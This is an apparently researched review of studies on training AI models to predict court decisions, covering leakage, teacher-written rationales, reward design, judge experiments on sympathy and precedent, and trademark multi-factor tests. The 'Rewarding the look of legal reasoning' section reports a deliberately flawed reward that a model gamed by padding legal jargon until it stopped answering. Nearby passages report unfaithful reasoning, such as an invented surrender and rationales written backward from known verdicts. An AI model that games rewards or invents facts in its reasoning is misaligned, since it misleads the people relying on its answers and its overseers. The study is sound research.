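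In a fairer test from the same study, the system wrote ten answers to each case and chose one. When a step checker trained on the Hong Kong data made the choice, the answer agreed with the courts 76.82% of the time, compared with about 74% to 75% for majority voting and other general methods. Legal knowledge about steps therefore seems to help in choosing an answer, but only by about two percentage points.

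The step checker itself learned partly from outcomes. Shi and colleagues scored each training step on whether it was correct, whether it advanced the argument, and how often the model reached the court's decision when it continued from that step. They kept the lowest of the three scores. On 160 steps that people had labeled, the checker was 85.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 80.6% without the correctness score and to 78.3% without the outcome score. The last two figures differ by only about four steps, but the outcome score was at least as useful as an AI model's judgment of correctness.

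The descriptions of the facts may hint at the result, as in other datasets based on court-written facts. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each description using the court's reasoning and judgment, to include enough information to support the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then looked for descriptions that revealed the result. Both the simple model and the full system take these descriptions as input, so any remaining hints would inflate both scores.

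A court's reasoning can reveal its verdict almost completely. In *ALARB*, Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) collected 13,344 cases from Saudi commercial courts and tested models with and without the court's reasoning. GPT-4o predicted the wrong verdict 29.9% of the time when given only the facts, and 2.7% of the time when also given the reasoning. Models made more mistakes when the researchers removed the last steps of the reasoning.

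Predicting an outcome from the court's own reasoning mostly tests reading comprehension. A third of the cases ended in dismissal, many because the court lacked jurisdiction, and a model that has read the court's explanation of this hardly has to predict anything. In a new case, the model has to produce the explanation itself.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B on the cases, including their reasoning. On 1,329 test cases where the model saw only the facts, training raised its share of fully correct verdicts from 15.8% to 37.3%, about the same as GPT-4o's. Wrong verdicts fell by much less, from 32.4% to 24.1%. The rest of the improvement came from verdicts that had been partly correct, which mostly differed from the court's in minor matters of style and expression, so the model probably learned a good deal about how Saudi courts word their verdicts. The study had no copy trained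 only on verdicts, so it can't show how much of either change came from the reasoning.

### Who wrote the reasons

In most of these studies, another AI system processed the courts' reasoning before the model was trained on it. Gemini turned the Korean judgments into issue trees, GPT-4 extracted the steps from the Hong Kong judgments, and a language model split the Saudi courts' reasoning into an average of six steps per case. The training data therefore contained the courts' reasoning as selected and worded by AI. When Lee and colleagues inspected 306 issues from their training data, the most common fault, at 5.2%, was a party's claim unsupported by the stated facts.

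*Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes PredEx, a dataset of 15,222 Indian judgments. Ten law students marked the passages that were pivotal to each judge's reasoning, with instructions not to add their own analysis, and senior experts resolved doubtful cases. This work took a year and a half. The researchers then gave models two kinds of instructions, one asking only for a prediction and the other for a prediction with an explanation.

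The other two studies hardly used judges' reasons. The best answers in the *LexReward* training data came from small language models. Kang and colleagues used rationales from a teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, that had already been given the judgment.

A teacher model that is given the verdict can write a rationale to fit it. In early experiments, Kang and colleagues did not restrict how the teacher explained the answer, and it worked backward from the label, much as Hutcheson described writing an opinion after his hunch. They then required it to reason forward through the four steps, from the facts to the sentence. The student model's final prison-term score was 0.551 with the forward rationales and 0.522 with the backward ones.

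The forward order makes the rationale more useful, but the teacher is still given the outcome before writing it. The problem is clearer in one of the Saudi study's three training tasks, which trains the model to justify a known result by giving it the facts, the regulations and the verdict and asking it for the reasoning.

The quality of the teacher made little difference. Kang and colleagues tried five teachers, from a 7-billion-parameter model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the student's final prison-term score ranged only from 0.532 to 0.558. If the student benefited mainly from the legal content of the rationales, the gap between weak and strong teachers would probably be larger. The student may benefit mainly from the four-step format and the reinforcement learning that follows.

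### Changing one decisive fact

Kang and colleagues also tested whether their models responded to the facts that matter in law. In 500 test cases, their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, the sum of money or the severity of an injury. A model passed if its statute, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

| Model | Share of cases passed |
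|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.43 |
| Imitation of forward rationales | 0.61 |
| Full method, backward rationales | 0.60 |
| Full method, forward rationales | 0.83 |

When trained on backward rationales, which are arguments built around a known answer, the full method did no better than imitation alone did with forward rationales. A model that learns from backward rationales seems to rely less on the facts, even after reinforcement learning with the same rewards.

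This is a much better test than average accuracy because a model can't pass it by recognizing what a typical case looks like. In *Marsh v. Pell*, the equivalent test would add that Marsh knew about the commission and agreed to it, then check whether the model now rules for Pell.

Kang and colleagues' test shows that changing a fact affects the model's prediction. They conclude that the written reasoning drives the predictions, but the test doesn't quite show this, because the model could respond to the fact directly and write its reasoning to match. A more direct test would alter a step in the written reasoning, leave the facts alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

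The changed-fact test included no model trained only on outcomes, which is a serious gap. A model trained on thousands of drug cases labeled only with prison terms might well learn that larger quantities bring longer terms. It could then pass many of these 500 cases without training on any court's reasoning.

### Rewarding the look of legal reasoning

A reward for reasoning can fail badly if it measures only how much an answer resembles legal writing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately built such a reward, which rewarded Qwen3-8B for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for being correct. They trained the model on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and tested it on 320 others.

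| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. It could write no more than 256 tokens, and the prompt required the answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length beyond what fit within the limit, so the model filled the space with legal prose and ran out of room before the answer. When it did answer, it was right about two thirds of the time, but it answered only about 35 questions, too few to show that it had kept its legal ability.

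Sahoo and Shenk also give a formal argument that such a reward favors not answering. If the reward counts only citations, jargon and length, adding "yes" or "no" to a response earns nothing. Under a length limit, the answer also takes up space that could have earned more reward. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answers or only ran out of space. Testing the model with a higher limit would settle this.

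The researchers also checked whether the citations had plausible case names, volumes and page numbers. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers to a smaller set of questions passed. A plausible name doesn't prove that the case exists, so a developer who rewards a model for citations has to look them up in a database.

Few developers would leave correctness out of the reward. The Korean reward and Kang and colleagues' reward both depend largely on whether the model gets the result right. The reward model in *LexReward* could more easily reward wrong answers, because it scores answers without comparing them to a correct one, although the model trained with it improved on tests that had correct answers.

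Weighting the outcome heavily doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful to the facts either. In one sample output published by Kang and colleagues, a man pushed his neighbor during a dispute over drainage pipes and broke the neighbor's leg. The printed facts don't include the man turning himself in, but the fourth step of the reasoning reduces his sentence because he surrendered voluntarily and confessed. The output got full marks for the statute and the charge, and 0.61 for the sentence because it predicted ten months and the real term was twelve. The reward doesn't depend on whether the facts in the reasoning appear in the case.

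### New kinds of case and the missing experiment

If courts' reasons teach a model a rule that carries over to new situations, they should help most on cases unlike those in training. The Korean, Hong Kong and Saudi studies each trained and tested models on cases from the same collection.

Kang and colleagues trained their models on cases with a single defendant, usually facing one charge, then tested them without further training on 1,000 cases with several charges and 800 with several defendants. The F1 score for predicting charges fell from 92.8 on ordinary cases to 83.6 on those with several charges and 72.4 on those with several defendants. The full method's lead over imitation alone grew from 5.7 points to 6.2 and 8.1, respectively. On prison terms, however, its lead shrank from 0.129 to about 0.105 on both kinds of harder case. Both models had learned from written reasoning, so these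 results compare two ways of using it.

The researchers did test the outcome-only reward on two outside datasets. On their own cases, from 2024 to 2026, the full method led it by 0.082 on prison terms. The lead was 0.077 on the older cases of CAIL2018 and 0.074 on another benchmark, LawBench. The advantage held up on other data, but if reasons were especially useful on unfamiliar cases, one might expect it to grow, and it was slightly smaller. The outside datasets still contained ordinary criminal cases, so they were only a mild test of how the method handles unfamiliar ones.

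None of these studies compares training on outcomes alone with training on courts' own reasons under equal conditions and then tests both models on a new kind of case. Such an experiment could avoid leakage by taking the facts from documents written before the decision, such as the parties' filings. A developer would then train four copies of the same model:

1. One learns only the outcomes.
2. One learns the outcomes and the court's own reasons.
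3. One learns the outcomes and rationales from a teacher model that has seen the verdict but not the opinion.
4. One learns the outcomes and reasons of similar length taken from unrelated cases.

If the second copy beat the third, that would show that published opinions contain useful information that a teacher model can't reconstruct from the verdict. If the two did equally well, developers could skip extracting judges' reasons. The fourth copy controls for the effects of extra text and legal style.

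A model takes longer to process an opinion than a one-word label, so it is hard to give every copy both the same data and the same amount of computing. The developer could run the comparison twice, once with the same cases for every copy and once with extra training for the outcome copy until it had used as much computing as the others. Each comparison would need several runs.

The test should use kinds of case that were left out of training entirely, and it should score only the predicted outcomes, so that no copy scores higher for writing in a style it was trained on. All four copies should also take the changed-fact test. PredEx could supply judges' reasons for the second copy, but its case descriptions come from the judgments, so someone would first have to find the parties' filings.

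## Do published reasons report why judges decided as they did?

Training on the reasons courts give can teach a model how judges decide only if those reasons are what caused the decisions. Nobody can check this by reading one opinion, but an experimenter can test it by giving many judges the same case with one detail randomly varied between them. If that detail affects their decisions but never appears in their explanations, the explanations leave out part of the cause.

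### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran this kind of experiment with US federal judges at an education program at Harvard. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal on a tablet. The file contained briefs from both sides, the agreed facts, the trial court's judgment, the statute and one precedent. The judges also wrote a short explanation of their decision.

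The case was closely based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The issue on appeal was whether that offense requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not.

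Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that described aiding and abetting as requiring specific direction, which favored acquittal. They gave the others a precedent that rejected the requirement. Neither precedent settled the appeal, because the tribunal had mentioned the requirement only in passing in the first case, and the defendant in the second belonged to the same army as the killers.

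They also varied the defendant. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had mocked the tribunal and told it he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The two men had given the same help with the same knowledge, so their later attitudes did not bear on the legal question.

In the experiment, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors who read a description of the experiment had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

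The study's *Online Appendix* contains every judge's decision and explanation. Three judges voted to reverse but wrote explanations for upholding the conviction, probably because they chose the wrong option on the screen. The table gives totals with these votes counted each way.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | Upheld the conviction | With the three votes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | Acquittal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
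| Horvat | Conviction | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Vuković | Acquittal | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Vuković | Conviction | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The correction narrows the gap between the defendants to 40 points, which chance alone would produce only about one time in fifty.

The explanations are almost entirely about the law and the general's conduct during the war. Spamann and Klöhn report that none mentions the defendant's character. One judge came closest, upholding Horvat's conviction because he had done nothing to stop the killings, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

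Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and only ten of them followed it. How they treated it seems to have depended on the defendant. Of the eleven who discussed it in Vuković's case, ten read it in a way that supported conviction, whichever precedent they had. In Horvat's case, five of nine did. One of Vuković's judges dismissed the statement about specific direction as a dictum. Another, who had the opposite precedent, also thought its statement was a dictum, but wrote, "I believe this dicta should be transformed into decisional law."

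These numbers are small, but they show why reading opinions one at a time reveals so little. The law was unsettled, so either position was defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares decisions across defendants, much as Oliphant compared the cases on promises not to compete.

The judges may have been sincere. Research on coherence-based reasoning, which the legal scholar Dan Simon applied to judges in the 1990s, suggests that a tentative conclusion changes how people see the evidence for it. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, a law firm's article on this research, describes how helpful facts become vivid and unhelpful ones fade until the outcome of a close case seems inevitable. A judge who felt inclined to free Horvat could honestly come to believe that the precedent was unclear. On this view, Hutcheson's hunch comes before the legal argument and changes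 how strong it looks. The experiment is consistent with this account but didn't test it, because the judges explained their views only once, after deciding.

### How far the result carries

The study was small, with 32 judges according to Spamann and Klöhn's working paper and 31 according to later articles. Both precedents were weak, so the result doesn't show that judges ignore a higher court's clear ruling.

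The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, and Horvat had worked with NATO to enforce a ban on Serbian flights. The experiment can't show which of these differences influenced the judges. A judge might also have taken remorse as evidence of the general's intent during the war, though it was an agreed fact that both men knew about the crimes.

A much larger version of the experiment produced a much smaller effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's. If the defendant had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The sample included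 29 American judges, so if their gap was close to 45 points, the average gap in the other six countries was probably about five.

This version added a stronger precedent, a disguised copy of the tribunal's actual decision in the real general's case, which had the same facts and ended in acquittal. Even so, judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than those who read the precedent on the other side, a difference that could easily be chance. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their explanations, the difference was eleven points. A citation may therefore be weak evidence that the precedent influenced the judge.

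The judges also chose a prison term, and they tended to choose a longer one when the instructions used a longer term as an example. A judge would hardly give such an arbitrary number as a reason, and may not notice its influence.

Explanations can also omit a legitimate ground. Chinese courts are not supposed to cite ordinary past decisions, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 of them the war-crimes appeal with one of three precedents. Of those who received the strong precedent for acquittal, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. The judges spent about three times as long reading the precedent as reading statutes, yet only 29% mentioned it in their explanations. China was one of seven countries studied, and the groups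 were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a model trained on such explanations would learn that precedent hardly matters, while one trained on outcomes could detect its influence.

In another experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 US federal judges to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other noneconomic harm. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the judge's home state used a firm rule or a looser standard for choosing between the two laws. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions.

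*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) suggests that many of these judges disliked the cap. Only 31% of them applied it, although it was the correct legal choice for 46% by the researchers' definition. If they did dislike it, they were influenced by a view about fair compensation rather than by their feelings about the parties. The standard also left them some discretion, so some departures may have been reasonable readings of the law.

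Together, the experiments are good evidence that judges' explanations can leave out things that influence them, but they don't show that opinions usually misreport the actual grounds for decisions. The most dramatic result, the 45-point gap, probably overstates how much a defendant's character matters to judges in general.

### Language models in the judges' place

In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of the four versions of the war-crimes appeal 25 times. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favored conviction, and in about three quarters of runs when the precedent favored acquittal. The choice of defendant made no significant difference. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn had found the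 same pattern in 91 students at elite US law schools.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. This did not work, and the model often wrote that Horvat's later efforts at reconciliation did not reduce his guilt. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, its answer was 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.

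GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included many thousands of opinions, but these evidently didn't lead it to predict a large sympathy effect. This supports the view that opinions don't reveal such effects. However, results from seven countries suggest that its nearly flat forecast may have been more reasonable than it looked.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 favored him at one of its two settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting.

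Some newer models reacted to sympathy and GPT-4o did not, more likely because the models differ than because GPT-4o received summaries of some documents. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have dropped the relevant details, which the newer models could read in the full documents. But by their own account, those details were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The summaries replaced only the trial judgment and the precedent.

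Later models have been at least as strict about following the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the car-accident case to GPT-5, which chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The human judges chose the correct state 52% of the time, or 61% if all eight versions of the case are weighted equally.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases, made by people and by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found a similar rigidity in the models. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was fair, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the law. People, including judges, tended to balance the two.

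### What each kind of training would absorb

Posner and Saran chose not to train GPT-4o further on published opinions, partly because the judges in the experiment never mention sympathy in their explanations, so such training would be unlikely to teach the model to consider it. Posner and Saran thought that if the model did come to resemble the judges, it would more plausibly have learned a statistical association between features of the case and the decision.

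A model trained on outcomes, however, learns such associations. If a developer trained it on only the facts and outcomes of thousands of appeals like these two, decided in the same proportions as in the experiment, it would learn to give Vuković an 87% chance of losing his appeal and Horvat a 41% chance. It could learn this even if no judge mentioned remorse, as long as the descriptions of the facts did.

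Training on the judges' reasons might not remove the effect either. A model that fitted the judges' reasons and outcomes together perfectly would still predict the same 87% and 41%, by producing different legal arguments for the two men. For Horvat, it would more often write that the question of specific direction was open. For Vuković, it would more often write that the statement favoring him was only a dictum.

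Real models don't fit their training data perfectly. A model trained on many legal explanations may learn the general rule but miss the subtle tendency to apply it differently to different people. The model would then learn only part of the sympathy effect, but none of the experiments on Korean, Hong Kong, Saudi or mainland Chinese cases tested this.

A developer who wants to exclude the effect could delete facts that the court's reasons never use. A model that couldn't tell the two generals apart would give both the same chance of losing, about 63%. It couldn't learn to favor Horvat, but it would treat the judges' reaction to him as random noise. Deletion could also remove legally relevant facts when courts leave a legitimate ground out of their reasons, as the Chinese judges did with precedent.

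Swapping the two defendants is a better check. Kang and colleagues changed a legally decisive fact and tested whether their model's prediction changed. A developer could instead change only the general's attitude and test whether the prediction stays the same.

Which result is better depends on what the model is for. A forecasting model should include any effect of remorse, because Horvat's lawyer would want to know that it might help his client. A model that decides cases should leave it out, because judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings toward litigants, as *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) points out.

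Posner and Saran are less sure that ignoring sympathy makes a better judge. They observe that human judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, which may help the public accept the law. They also argue that unless students are better judges than professionals, a model that decides like students must be worse than professionals.

That inference is premature, because students may be worse at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be better at ignoring a defendant's irrelevant attitudes. Flexibility is also easier to defend in the car-accident case, where a judge might think an arbitrary cap is unfair to a badly injured woman. Treating two generals differently for the same conduct is much harder to defend.

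The worst result would be a model that learns to decide cases by judges' sympathies and writes opinions that hide them. Posner and Saran think an AI judge whose stated reasons differed from its actual ones would be hard to accept in a democracy. A lawyer who appealed its decision would be arguing against reasons that had little to do with how the case was decided.

### Whether writing changes the decision

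Judges often say that writing disciplines them, because some results they favor "won't write." Oldfather collects several such statements in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008). Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1995 that reasoning that seemed sound in one's head could look half-baked on paper.

In a 2017 interview, the same judge said that he first looked for a sensible resolution to a dispute, ignoring the law, and then checked whether a Supreme Court precedent or other legal obstacle stood in the way. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, a paper on how judges find support for the results they want, quotes him as saying that such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around." His two statements are compatible, because having to write an opinion can rule out a result that no respectable argument supports and still leave a judge free to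 choose among the rest. In the war-crimes appeal, an opinion for either side would have been easy to write, so having to write one could do little to remove the influence of sympathy.

Oldfather also reviewed psychological research on putting thoughts into words. He concluded that writing usually either improves a decision or has no effect. But for some tasks, people make worse judgments when they try to explain them, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. He thought this was most likely in cases that depend on a complex set of facts and on impressions that are hard to express. He warned that the experiments were done in settings very unlike a courtroom.

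If he is right, reasons are more useful as training data for some kinds of case than for others. An opinion on a technical point of law may contain most of what persuaded the judge, while an opinion on whether a witness was lying may contain little of it. A model trained to explain credibility decisions step by step could do worse than one trained only on the outcomes.

In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four preregistered experiments on cases where applying a legal rule would be unfair. They tested whether having to give reasons changes people's willingness to depart from the rule, and whether a past departure affects later, easier cases in which the rule and fairness agree. In their 2026 comparison with AI, they report that requiring reasons affected people but had little effect on the language models.

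If having to write reasons changes what people decide, in either direction, then the reasons are partly a cause of the outcome and not just an account written afterward. If it makes so little difference to what a language model decides, the model's explanation may be a weaker guide to its decision. But the models in that study were already following the rule closely, so writing reasons may have had little room to change their decisions.

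### Candor, appeals and who writes the opinion

Some legal scholars think judges have a duty to be honest in their opinions. David Shapiro argued in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) that other limits on judges' power do little if judges are free to believe one thing about the law and write another. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman defended a duty to publish only reasons that the judge believes justify the decision.

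These duties are good grounds for criticizing a judge who knowingly invents a legal excuse. They are less useful to a developer who wants accurate data, because a judge can believe everything in an opinion and still not know what caused the decision. The judges who decided Horvat's case could have met Schwartzman's standard without noticing that Vuković would have lost on the same argument.

The prospect of an appeal may constrain judges more. A higher court reads the opinion and can reverse a decision that the stated reasons don't support, so a trial judge has a practical motive to reach results he can defend. Spamann and colleagues cite *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage, which lower courts followed even if they had previously decided the other way. The judges in the experiments faced no appeal and published nothing under their names, so sympathy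 may have influenced them more than it influences judges in court. But an appeal is a poor check where the law doesn't settle the question, because the higher court may find either result acceptable.

Opinions are also an uncertain record of a judge's thinking because, according to Oldfather, most US judges now mainly edit opinions that their law clerks have drafted. A clerk who knows which side the judge favors is in much the same position as the teacher models that wrote rationales after seeing the verdict. The clerk can supply a good argument for the result, but it may not be the argument that persuaded the judge. A judge who adopts the draft still makes its argument the court's official reason, so clerk drafting matters less to a developer who wants a model to learn public norms.

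AI tools may also help write opinions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, an account of a lecture by Eric Posner, says that surveys suggest most federal judges use AI in some capacity. This includes research and other tasks, so it doesn't show how many opinions AI has helped draft. The article also describes an appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said so in writing.

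Other uses of AI by judges are harder to trace. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that a trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* he had used AI to help with a case about Texas election law. In February 2026, a federal appeals court reviewing one of his decisions on that subject quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment," but it could not tell whether the interview was about the case it was reviewing.

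If judges adopt AI drafts without saying so, a model trained on recent opinions will learn partly from other models. It might then learn to set fairness aside when told to follow the law, as those models do, and a developer would mistake this for what courts do. Opinions from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, largely avoid that problem, though clerks wrote many of them.

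## Multi-factor tests: what courts list and what predicts the result

Judges' explanations are easiest to compare with their decisions when the law gives judges a list of factors to weigh. Such a standard, called a multi-factor test, assigns no fixed weights to the factors. American courts often go through the factors one by one and say which side each favors, so a researcher can record these findings and see which ones correlate with winning.

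The best-studied example comes from trademark law. The owner of a brand name can stop a rival from using a similar one if consumers are likely to be confused about who makes the rival's product. Beebe (2006) points out in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* that a court would ideally survey every consumer. Since it can't, it uses factors to estimate what the survey would find. Almost every federal appeals court tells trial judges to consider five: how similar the marks (names or logos) are, how closely related the goods are, how strong the older mark is, whether anyone has actually been confused, and whether the defendant meant to confuse people. Most add a few more, for a total of six to ten.

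Some factors are on the lists by accident. In a 1961 case, the defendant happened to argue that its business had high standards, and courts in New York have considered the quality of the defendant's goods ever since. Another influential list leaves out how careful the buyers are, apparently because that was the point in dispute and the court listed only the others.

Copyright law has a shorter test for fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The statute lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market.

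### Which findings go with winning

Beebe coded 331 federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004. His main analysis covers the 192 in which a judge ruled after a trial or on a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop using the mark. He could classify 90% of the results correctly from one fact, whether the court had counted the similarity of the marks in the plaintiff's favor. Adding the finding on related goods raised this to 96%.

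A sequence of five questions correctly classified the results of 97% of 192 opinions. The defendant won all 71 opinions in which the similarity of the marks did not favor the plaintiff. Among the rest, the plaintiff won all 65 in which the court found that the defendant had meant to confuse consumers, and another 21 in which it found actual confusion. Questions about related goods and the strength of the mark correctly classified 29 of the last 35.

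Courts regularly say that no single factor decides a case, but these results contradict them. It makes sense that plaintiffs lose when the marks are dissimilar, because consumers are unlikely to confuse them. The influence of bad faith is more surprising, since consumers can't see a defendant's motives, and the federal appeals court in New York has called intent largely irrelevant. Yet plaintiffs won 65 of the 67 cases in which the judge found bad faith, and trial judges under that court treated intent much as other trial judges did. Beebe thinks intent has too much influence on a question that should be about consumers.

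Courts also deny that they simply count factors, but counting would have predicted their decisions well. The side that won fewer factors won the case in only 18 of the 331 opinions, about 5%. A count is therefore about as accurate as the two-factor rule, though the two rules describe very different ways of deciding. Both can predict well because the findings within an opinion usually favor the same side.

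Beebe calls it stampeding when a few factors decide the case and the judge's findings on the rest conform. He scored each opinion by subtracting the share of factors against confusion from the share favoring it. When plaintiffs won at trial, the average score was 0.79, roughly seven factors to one on a list of eight, and 36% of those opinions scored 1, meaning every factor favored the plaintiff. When defendants won, the factors were much more mixed.

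Judges can easily make some factors fit the overall result. If the defendant's goods are worse than the plaintiff's, a judge can say that they endanger the plaintiff's reputation. If they are just as good, a judge can say that consumers will more easily confuse the two. Another factor is whether the plaintiff is likely to expand into the defendant's market. In 20 opinions, the court said this factor was irrelevant because the two companies already competed, but still counted it in the plaintiff's favor.

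The findings can also agree for more innocent reasons. Plaintiffs seldom sue unless several factors favor them, and the factors overlap. When courts separately considered whether the two companies sold through similar outlets, their finding matched the one on whether the goods were related 74% of the time. The law can also require consistency. National Law Review's *Bank on It* (2025) describes a dispute over the name ASPIRE for financial services, in which a federal appeals court required the same finding about the companies' services across three factors.

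### Skipping and merging factors

Courts do not always analyze every factor on the list. In *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, Lim hand-coded 188 infringement cases from 2016 to 2021 and found courts "economizing", or analyzing only a handful of factors, and "folding" one factor into another. Outcomes depended mostly on actual confusion, similar marks and competing products. Appeals courts seem to tolerate these practices, since they upheld more than 80% of the decisions they reviewed. In *Trademark Confusion Simplified* (2022), Lim describes multi-factor tests as "smokescreens" that make a decision based on a few considerations look more coherent.

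In the earlier sample, trial courts left out only about a tenth of the factors on their lists. The two studies chose their cases differently, so the omission rate may not have really changed. Omissions are a problem for a developer who turns opinions into training data, because a missing factor may mean that nobody offered evidence on it, that the court thought it unimportant, or that the court dealt with it under another heading.

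### Two factors out of thirteen

Reichert (2026), in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, makes the strongest claim that most factors matter little. He studied the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal in the US Patent and Trademark Office that decides whether companies can register trademarks. The board uses thirteen factors from a 1973 case involving the chemical company DuPont. The first two are the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods or services.

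Reichert had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read about 4,000 board decisions from 2000 to 2025. For each pair of marks the board compared, the language model scored every factor from −5 to +5 and quoted a supporting passage. In an earlier draft, Reichert reported that a statistical model using only the first two factors classified 99.37% of the results correctly, while one using all thirteen classified 99.79% correctly. In the published version, Reichert tested the statistical models on data held back from fitting. Adding the other eleven factors then lowered accuracy from 99.46% to 99.18%, a difference of only about 13 of the 4,651 comparisons.

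An even simpler rule, which predicts confusion only when both factors favor it, reached 99.55%. The draft gives a breakdown for a slightly larger set.

| The board's findings | Comparisons | Confusion found |
|---|---|---|
| Marks similar and goods related | 3,405 | 3,386 |
| Marks similar only | 537 | 3 |
| Goods related only | 538 | 1 |
| Neither | 277 | 0 |

The board found confusion in 71% of the comparisons in this table, although the draft elsewhere describes a nearly even split between findings of confusion and no confusion. Always guessing "confusion" would therefore have been right 71% of the time, but the rule is still far more accurate than that.

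Other factors mattered in some of the exceptions. The board found that shoppers might connect TREK snack bars with the famous TREK bicycles, partly because they could come across the bars in bike shops. In another case, it allowed a second El Burro restaurant because eleven other businesses already used the name for Mexican restaurants.

Reichert concludes that the other eleven factors are an expensive ritual, and suspects that multi-factor tests in general come down to one or two considerations. He cites Beebe's 2008 and 2020 studies of fair-use opinions. In the first, Beebe found that whether a use was transformative (broadly, whether it gave the copied material a new purpose or meaning) had "nearly dispositive force" on the result. According to Reichert, the second study found that courts allowed the copying in about 92% of cases where the first factor, purpose and character, favored it.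 Rulings on the first factor and on fair use therefore tend to go together, but a judge who already favored the copier might have been more willing to call the use transformative.

In *Reading list and comments*, Tushnet welcomes Reichert's trademark results but objects to applying them to courts. The board mostly considers registration in the abstract, while a court hearing an infringement claim looks at how the companies actually use their marks. Evidence of intent or actual confusion is therefore much rarer before the board. In Reichert's draft, actual confusion weighed in either direction in only 16.3% of comparisons. Tushnet also thinks Reichert understates how important Beebe found intent to be. Dropping intent from a model of infringement cases because it hardly matters in registration cases would be a mistake.

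The draft is also too harsh in accusing courts of lying about the test, or at least of being deeply mistaken. The board and its appeals court often call the first two factors "key considerations". IP Update's *“X” marks the spot* reports a dispute between a cigar company and a vaping company in which the appeals court also accepted that one factor can decide a case.

### What 99% accuracy measures

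Like models that read court-written facts, these models rely on findings that nobody has before the decision. A lawyer advising the snack-bar company would have had to predict whether the board would consider snack bars related to bicycles. Reichert argues that parties settle clear cases, so the cases that reach a decision tend to be close ones. If so, and if two findings determine the result in nearly all of them, the parties must mostly have been arguing about those two findings. Most of the legal judgment then goes into deciding what counts as similar or related, and the accuracy figures do not measure how hard that is.

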